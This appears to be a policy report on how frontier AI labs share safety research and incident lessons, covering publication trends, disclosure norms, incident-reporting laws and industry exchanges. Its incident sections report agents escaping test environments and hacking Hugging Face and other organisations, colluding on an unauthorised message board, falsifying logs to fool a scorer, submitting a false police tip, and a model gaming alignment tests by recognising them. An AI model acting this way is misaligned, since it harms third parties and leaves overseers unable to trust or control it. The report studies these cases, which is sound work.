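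For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. On this measure, about one in six of the companies' papers concerned safety, compared with one in eight of the universities' papers. One drawback of this method is that a lab's total would fall if it wrote more papers with outsiders, even if it published just as often.

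The study found some evidence that institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence that labs became more secretive about safety, because the figures cover all generative AI research and the companies published alignment and testing papers at a faster rate over the same period. Output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so commercial secrecy cannot be the whole explanation.

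Neither study can show the effect of automation, since the later one ends a month after Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code. A count of papers for 2026 would also have to be adjusted for labs doing more research. If a lab published twice as many safety papers but produced four times as many results, the share of its results that other labs could read would fall by half.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

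In spring 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish research by introducing stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind now waited six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, for general use today.

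The word "strategic" suggests that the embargo was meant to protect commercially valuable ideas, but it could also cover some safety papers. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work that made Google's models look weaker or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A good safety evaluation may do either, so DeepMind plausibly delayed some safety papers, though this doesn't establish that it delayed any particular one.

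Some of the company's safety researchers kept publishing. In December 2025 its interpretability team published a long account of its change of direction, which linked to the team's negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

The evidence of delay is firmer for one safety document. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. Google had promised at a 2024 summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. A rival would lose little from the three-week delay and probably more from the document's brevity.

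A six-month embargo is more serious, because the paper's advice is then as dated as a researcher's would be after a six-month non-compete.

### From one lab's paper to another lab's work

OpenAI published its paper on weak-to-strong supervision 28 months before Anthropic gave the problem to its AI agents. It is hard to say how much the paper alone influenced Anthropic's work, because Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic may also have worked on the problem earlier without publishing anything.

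Other results have had a visible influence much sooner. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

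About two months after the release, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) used this result as a case study in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why their team at Google DeepMind had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of practical safety problems. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda listed the Anthropic work among the case studies that had influenced his thinking. However, the team had been changing direction over the past year, so a result from that autumn cannot have started the change. Citing the result as a good example also doesn't show that the team used the method on its own models.

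Sometimes a published method comes back to the lab improved. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how small changes at one point in a model would affect a later point. The original lens took a plain average of the Jacobians from many positions in a text:

J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) ÷ n

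Some positions contributed mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the model's activity into clusters, fits one Jacobian to each cluster and combines them using learned weights:

J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₖJₖ

In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The new version also uses an improvement from the R-lens, a variant posted on the web forum LessWrong. Anthropic's original paper, the forum post and the combined method all came out within a year. The team released its code and ready-made lenses, so another lab could try them the same day.

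A finding can change a rival lab's priorities even if the rival adopts no new method. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites this finding, along with Anthropic's own results, as a reason to work harder on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

These cases are visible because both sides published. If a lab used a rival's published method in training without disclosing it, outsiders couldn't trace it. Publication may therefore have spread more safety knowledge than these examples suggest. But the examples also make publication look more important than private routes, which leave even less evidence.

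Labs can also ignore what their rivals publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had published on each criterion would have scored 54%.

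The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The median score there was 20%, while the best commitments combined would have earned 75%. Companies can understand a rival's commitment and still decide that it is too burdensome, and some may follow good practices that they haven't written down. But the scores are a reason not to assume that a safety practice has spread just because it has been published.

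### What papers and system cards leave out

The same study found that the frameworks seldom define how much risk a company will accept. All 12 scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. They also tended to say that a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development. A rival can learn from a framework which dangers the company worries about, but not what test result would make it stop.

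Most papers also leave out failed attempts, although interpretability researchers have found a low-effort way to share some of them. In its *Circuits Updates* series, Anthropic's interpretability team includes minor findings it is unlikely ever to write a paper about, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This is close to a written version of the informal conversations between labs. It may not work as well for other subjects. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, and a failed test of a company's safeguards would be much more sensitive.

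Companies leave out training details partly because these can reveal their plans. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that even naming an internal model's family could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. They suggest disclosing such details to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

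Results on unreleased models are scarce for similar reasons, but labs publish some. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic reported detailed benchmark scores and a large jump in the model's hacking ability. A rival building a model of similar strength would have had some warning of what to test for.

What companies learn from ordinary use of their products may be their least visible knowledge. Only about 4% of the company papers that Strauss and colleagues collected dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or factual errors. Outside researchers published more on most of these subjects, but they lack the companies' user logs and internal incident reports.

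### Research closer to the product

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. Lindsey says that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety now or within 18 months, including work on catching misaligned behaviour during training and real use.

Such work may be harder to publish than an experiment on a small open model, which reveals nothing about a company's own systems. An investigation into why Claude attacked someone's computer, for example, may depend on private logs and training data. But Lindsey argues that incidents like this have increased the need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment", and the team has contributed to published investigations of several.

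The first change may be in where labs report their results. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and reported this in a system card. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their data, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. A study using the same methods could show publication falling at a lab that shares as many findings as before.

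Rival labs might still learn fewer techniques they can use if researchers spend more of their time on urgent investigations of their own company's models. Those labs may read about more problems, but a system card usually describes how a model behaved, whereas a good methods paper explains how to run the experiment.

### Information that could help attackers

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations by users or the model. A lab can generally explain how it trains a model to follow a set of written principles without revealing a specific weakness. But if it publishes exactly what its monitoring system looks for, someone may work out how to avoid detection.

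Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection. Researchers may publish little on these topics because they fear helping attackers, or because they see filtering as routine engineering that would not make an interesting paper.

It is hard to decide how much of a stress test to publish. If a lab discovers that a model can fool a certain kind of monitor, others using that kind of monitor need to know, but the prompts that fooled it are more dangerous to share. The lab could publish the type of monitor, the conditions under which it failed and how often, and leave out the prompts. Its rivals would be warned but would need to develop their own test, which could take a long time for a team with little evaluation experience.

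A misaligned model could also use published information to get around safety measures, a danger that Charnock and colleagues mention. Labs train their models on large amounts of public text, so a detailed description of a monitor could eventually end up in the training data of the models being monitored.

Labs sometimes share unpublished safety material with a few outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States unpublished versions of the classifiers that screen for harmful requests. The testers found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. A third company with the same weakness would not learn about it from these tests unless someone told it privately.

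### Five proposed norms

Several proposals would change what labs publish by default. Not all of their supporters go as far as the norm in the first column.

| Norm | Who supports it, or something close | Main cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety work by default | Strauss and colleagues, for logs and incident data from high-impact systems | Competitors get useful techniques, and critics get evidence of harm |
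| Release evaluation code | The STREAM reporting standard, which requires a list of elicitation methods | Staff time, and a test that loses value once it is public |
| Publish negative results | Collins, who wanted papers to say how many trials an experiment took | Time spent writing, while rivals avoid the same dead ends |
| Delay or limit what could help attackers | Delaney and colleagues, for some research on defeating safeguards | Less credit and less outside scrutiny |
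| Disclose internal deployments | Charnock and colleagues | Setting up the reports, and hints about strategy |

The main objection to publishing by default is that some safety methods also improve a lab's products. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Labs would want exceptions for such discoveries, and somebody would have to decide which exceptions to grant.

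Automation would make these decisions the slowest part of publishing. If one employee needed an hour to check each of the 1,601 short papers from Chen and colleagues' project for commercial secrets and dangerous details, the work would take 40 working weeks. A lab could have agents check the papers first and send only doubtful cases to people, but it would have to trust the agents to recognise those cases.

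If AI research is automated, evaluation code should remain more useful to other labs than most written knowledge, since their agents can run it without an explanation from its author. But public tests become less useful over time. Strauss and colleagues write that benchmarks draw on failures researchers already know how to measure, and on data the next model has almost certainly seen in training. A lab could release the code and keep some of the questions private. Including a check for whether the model recognises that it is being tested would also help, because a rival that ran only Anthropic's original tests on a model like Sonnet 4.5 could have concluded that the model behaved perfectly.

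Critics can fairly ask who would read every negative result. Agents record their failures anyway, so publishing them would take a lab very little extra work, but many would be worth little to a rival whose own agents could repeat the experiment for a few dollars. Failures in full-sized models are more expensive to reproduce, and few organisations could have afforded to repeat Anthropic's disappointing production test of its agents' weak-to-strong method. A norm that covered only expensive failures would give other labs most of the benefit with much less to read. But following it would mean publishing the results that reveal the most about how a company trains its models.

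Almost everyone accepts some limits on publishing information that could help attackers. But a company could describe a commercial secret as a security risk, and outsiders cannot easily check this without seeing the secret. A fixed delay in publication also harms other labs more as research speeds up. Labs could instead publish a weakness as soon as they have fixed it, as software companies often do with security flaws. That works for a fault in one company's filter, but it could be dangerous if other labs' models had the same fault and nobody had warned those labs. Withholding details may also protect less than it used to, because an attacker's agents could work out some of them by experiment.

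The proposal for internal deployments is the most detailed of the five. Charnock and colleagues want labs to report on any model they use for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the same model. They would give priority to four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the lab monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
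- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report after any significant change in their use of internal models, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would see the sensitive details. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but its law does not specify which facts about the models a lab must disclose. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their proposal, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a lab has to list its internal models and set up a way of reporting on them.

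Anthropic already publishes measures of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. It has been less willing to make binding commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the company's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

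More disclosure could backfire. A lab that sees a rival move computing power into automated research may hurry to do the same. Companies might look less closely at their own practices if they had to publish what they found. They might also point to a competitor's weaker rules as proof that their own were good enough. Charnock and colleagues think that summaries and confidential reports can manage most of these problems.

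Unlike the other norms, this one would become more informative as AI systems took over the research. Outsiders learn little from the share of training changes reviewed by a human expert while people write all the code, but they would learn a great deal from it once agents do. The first answer is probably the most useful to a rival, because it lists behaviours that another lab has learned to watch for and that the rival could test for too. However, the list could be up to 90 days out of date by the time a rival read it.

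A rival would also have to decide whether to believe a lab's report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a lab could understate its risks if nobody outside could check, though they think companies have little incentive to mislead, since regulators can use a published report against them later. False statements are easier to catch this way than omissions. If a lab left out a worrying behaviour, its rivals would probably find out only when their own models started doing the same.

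## Lessons from incidents: who learns of them and how

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar behaviour, and it found three cases within another day. The safety lesson had reached a rival lab in less than a week, although nobody had changed jobs and OpenAI had not yet published a technical report. Other incidents that year took months to become known.

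### From the break-in to the full report

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

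| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, then resumes testing |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice, without knowing which model was responsible |
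| July 19–20 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert, and the company links its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 28 | OpenAI adds details, alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face |
| July 29 | METR and Redwood Research agree to investigate |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a 37-page technical report, and the outside investigators publish 91 pages |

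The early warning signs did not spread far even inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a security flaw, as software companies routinely do, but its timeline mentions no similar warning to other labs about the agents' behavior.

OpenAI disclosed its role two days after its own alert. But Hugging Face had already published its notice and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have been as open about something no outsider had noticed. Public databases couldn't have replaced OpenAI's disclosure. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a July 20 entry in an international incident monitor, described the breach but did not name the developer.

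Other companies wanted more detail than the first statement contained. By July 24, AI executives were pressing OpenAI to explain how the incident had happened, according to Fortune (2026). The technical report came out a month later.

### A rival checks its own records

Anthropic began its review on July 23 in response to OpenAI's disclosure, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its hacking tests that day and examined 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything.

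Once Anthropic knew that a model under test might reach real systems, it could find these cases without OpenAI's code, logs or staff, because it already had the transcripts to check. A lab whose agents can search its records can act on a short warning like this even if nobody there has spoken to the people who saw the original incident.

Anthropic encouraged other labs to run similar reviews. A lab that did so and found nothing would have had little reason to announce it, so it is hard to tell how many followed the advice. But a government tester, Britain's AISI, disclosed on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and has since changed that practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting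 incident* (2026).

Anthropic's first account of its own incidents was partly wrong. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. A lab that had read only the July report might have checked only its network settings. Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January, because its first AI-run search left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Publishing quickly let other labs start looking sooner, but they also needed to read the later correction.

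Anthropic then built tests from the incidents, some recreating its own cases and one using parts of the attack on Hugging Face. In a misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

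### What the investigators could see

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, spoke with nine of the company's researchers and, with heavy help from AI, read transcripts from about 1,300 agents.

OpenAI limited the examination to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it had responded. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Another lab would probably want those details most, since they could show whether its own training has the same fault.

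OpenAI partly answered that question in its follow-up. During one training run that contributed to the model, complex forms of cheating became more common, and training then reinforced them. The company also reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Other labs could quickly check their own tests for tasks that no model has ever solved, and make sure agents can safely give up on them.

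METR wants deeper investigations of the worst incidents, with outside experts able to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Its agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. The Anthropic agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information.

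### Most of the delay comes before anyone notices

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites or working around restrictions on data. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did not name the affected organisations and gave less detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

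On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The more serious incidents also show how much of the delay can come before a lab knows that anything has happened.

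| Incident | Time before the lab noticed | Time from noticing to telling the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days |
| The earliest incidents in Anthropic's July report | about 3 months | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | about 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks |

These are incidents that labs eventually found and chose to publish, so typical delays could be longer. But in all three rows, the lab took longer to notice the problem than to tell others about it, so better monitoring might spread lessons sooner than a promise to publish faster would. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system had not been running on those tests.

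### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report certain incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how.

| Rules | What a lab must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What other labs see |
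|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Injury or death after a lab loses control of a model or someone tampers with or steals its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
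| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, after amendments | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | At most, what the office includes in its yearly report |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely |

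A rival lab therefore learns little from any of these reports. A yearly summary could arrive after several new generations of models, with too little detail to repeat a test. Shorter deadlines would help less than they seem to, because they start only when the lab discovers the incident. New York's deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, which would have made little difference to an incident that went unnoticed for seven months.

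California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and no one was reported hurt. The law also covers deception, but only if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agents tried to falsify records of their work, but in the cases METR and Redwood Research saw, their stated aim was to fool an automated scorer.

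OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Chan, Winter and colleagues also find that mandatory reporting does not adequately cover AI systems doing research inside labs, and suggest that governments require reports of incidents involving these systems.

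GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.
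7. Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry gets the lessons.

The first two would probably have brought the Hugging Face incident, and perhaps the warning signs in May, within California's law. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which spent days investigating an attacker it could not identify. Only the seventh would directly get a lesson to another lab. Without it, governments could learn much more about AI incidents from the other six while rival labs learned no more than they do now.

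A rule on near misses would also need a careful threshold. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. A second search by Claude found no new incidents as serious as the four already known. A state office that received every transcript with a sign of internet access would learn very little.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future laws. It concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has followed California's approach, so a weakness in California's threshold could spread to other states.

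### Two industries that learned from near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

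The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send it confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes lessons in alerts, a newsletter and a public database. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

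The nuclear industry had a similar failure. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, partly because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send clearer instructions to similar plants, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not received them by March 1979, when they made much the same mistake and part of the reactor core melted.

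Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO inspects each American nuclear plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies. It gives the plant a confidential rating, which can affect its insurance costs. It also studies incidents and tells members what to change, and its inspectors check whether they have done so. Publication includes no such check, so a lab can read about a rival's safety practice and still ignore it.

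Neither system would transfer easily to AI labs. Removing names protects a pilot because there are many thousands of pilots, but there are only a few frontier labs, so readers could probably guess which one had about 700 agents attacking another company. Power companies could share freely because most served separate areas and did not compete for customers. But AI labs, like power companies, face the risk that one company's accident will bring restrictions on all of them.

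### When an AI system causes or records the event

The aviation system depends on people noticing mistakes and choosing to report them. Immunity encourages them to report because they could otherwise lose their licence and career. It would not encourage an AI agent in the same way, but it could still encourage the staff who supervise agents. GovAI's proposed safe harbours could similarly encourage companies to report. But if automation leaves fewer people watching the work, fewer will notice mistakes to report.

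Agents could report incidents themselves. Some of the agents that found the message board recognised that the others were doing something wrong and refused to join in. A lab could give such agents a direct way to alert its safety team within seconds. But it would be unwise to rely on this alone, because more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part.

Labs also have logs, which can be much more complete than a pilot's memory. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Labs that want others to learn from incidents may need to give trusted investigators access to models without those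 restrictions.

But the agents that cause an incident may tamper with the evidence. METR and Redwood Research found that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained small falsified passages, apparently written by agents testing the technique. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and accepting the agents' point of view too readily, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Anthropic found a related weakness in one of its new monitors, which would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

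Investigators could reduce these problems by keeping logs where agents cannot change them and by having another company's model check the analysis. People would still need to read a sample of the original records.

INPO's approach may therefore suit automated research better than the aviation system does, because inspectors can look for problems that nobody has reported. The inspectors could come from an industry body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or from an outside evaluator with standing access to a lab. Either organisation would still need people who understood the lab's work well enough to recognise a near miss in its logs.

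### Sharing between governments

On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting that involved the European Commission and 22 countries, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong compared the idea to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then look for a secure way to exchange it.

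Wong pointed out that businesses and governments that use AI also see serious failures, which existing rules may not require anyone to report. Collecting their experience would bring in people outside the labs, whose number is growing as AI spreads. But they can't see what happens inside a lab before it releases a model. The pilot would also share information between countries first, so it would help other labs only if governments passed the lessons on.

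The United States and China have agreed on something narrower, a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The United States announced both after a summit in September 2026, Axios reported. The channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into systems in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. It could also carry a technical warning to labs in the other country, including the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. But each government would have to trust the other with evidence of its own companies' failures, and a warning without the useful details might not help anyone find the same problem.

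## Information-sharing bodies and competition law

Under incident-reporting laws, labs send information to governments, which pass little of it on to other labs. Labs can also warn each other directly. Six American companies have had a formal way to do this since March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

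### What the Forum's members agreed to share

All the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak that works or training data that someone has poisoned.
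- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission. Members might tell each other who is attacking and how.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

A single agreement saves a lot of negotiation. Six companies would need 15 separate agreements (6 × 5 ÷ 2) to cover every pair, and the Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections of this one with its members' experts and lawyers.

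The agreement best suits lessons from incidents that exposed a flaw or a dangerous ability. It could also cover some evaluation know-how, since a lab that warns others about an ability may explain how it got the model to show it. Alignment techniques and failed safety research don't clearly fit any of the categories. For example, the published terms give Anthropic no obvious way to tell its rivals why its agents' weak-to-strong method failed on a production model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details about how the exchange works are public, so the agreement may be broader than the summary.

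### What they have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. The examples range from collections of jailbreaks to "enhanced safety protocols", a phrase vague enough to include some alignment work. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets for prompts about biology and hacking that have both legitimate and dangerous uses.

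The Forum did not say how many items its members had shared, which members had supplied them, or whether any had prevented harm. It has good reason to keep the items confidential, since a jailbreak can help attackers as well as defenders. But it could safely publish how many warnings members shared each year, how many of the six companies sent at least one, how long they typically took to send it, and how often a recipient changed something as a result. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members use the exchange often or seldom.

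The clearest public example concerns business as much as safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models in breach of their terms of service. All three lose if competitors train cheaper imitations on these results, and none gives up much by telling the others how to spot the copying. Sharing a good alignment method is harder because it may help the recipient compete with the company that shared it.

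The Hugging Face incident was a tougher test of the exchange. The warning signs that OpenAI staff noticed in May seem to fall under model autonomy, which the Forum lists as a capability of concern, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are members. But Anthropic began checking its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. OpenAI may have sent a confidential warning that nobody acted on. More likely it sent none, since members can only warn each other about a danger that someone in the company has recognised, and the signs did not spread far even inside OpenAI.

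The exchange was originally for members only, but in the February update the Forum said it intended to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies. It does not appear to have announced that any have joined. The only later item on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page is a May 2026 brief on incident reporting and response. Felstead's list of six members did not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, France's Mistral or the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. Inviting the Chinese companies would be awkward because the Forum helps its members catch Chinese competitors copying their models.

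### Whether members give as well as take

Banks, power companies and other industries have run similar exchanges for cyber threats, often called information sharing and analysis centres, since around the turn of the century. A typical warning might list the internet addresses an attacker is using. It is short, a computer can act on it right away, and it reveals little about the sender's business. A jailbreak prompt shares these traits, but an explanation of how to train a more honest model does not.

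Figures from a related American government programme are discouraging. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations received threat data from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free Department of Homeland Security service, but only six outside the federal government sent any back. The department's inspector general later found that the amount of threat data shared through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

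The Forum has an advantage over a service like this because it is small. Each of its six members can see who contributes, and they may become less helpful to a company that only takes, as steel minimills did with rivals who never returned a favour. But a small exchange is also fragile. If two labs supply most of the warnings and one stops because it thinks it is giving away too much, the others could lose half of what they receive.

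AI agents could make contributing easier by writing up each new jailbreak in a standard format and removing anything that identifies the model. Labs might then exchange many more jailbreaks, but not much more of the knowledge that is harder to put in a standard format.

### A standards authority run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, for an American body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the body could afford excellent staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

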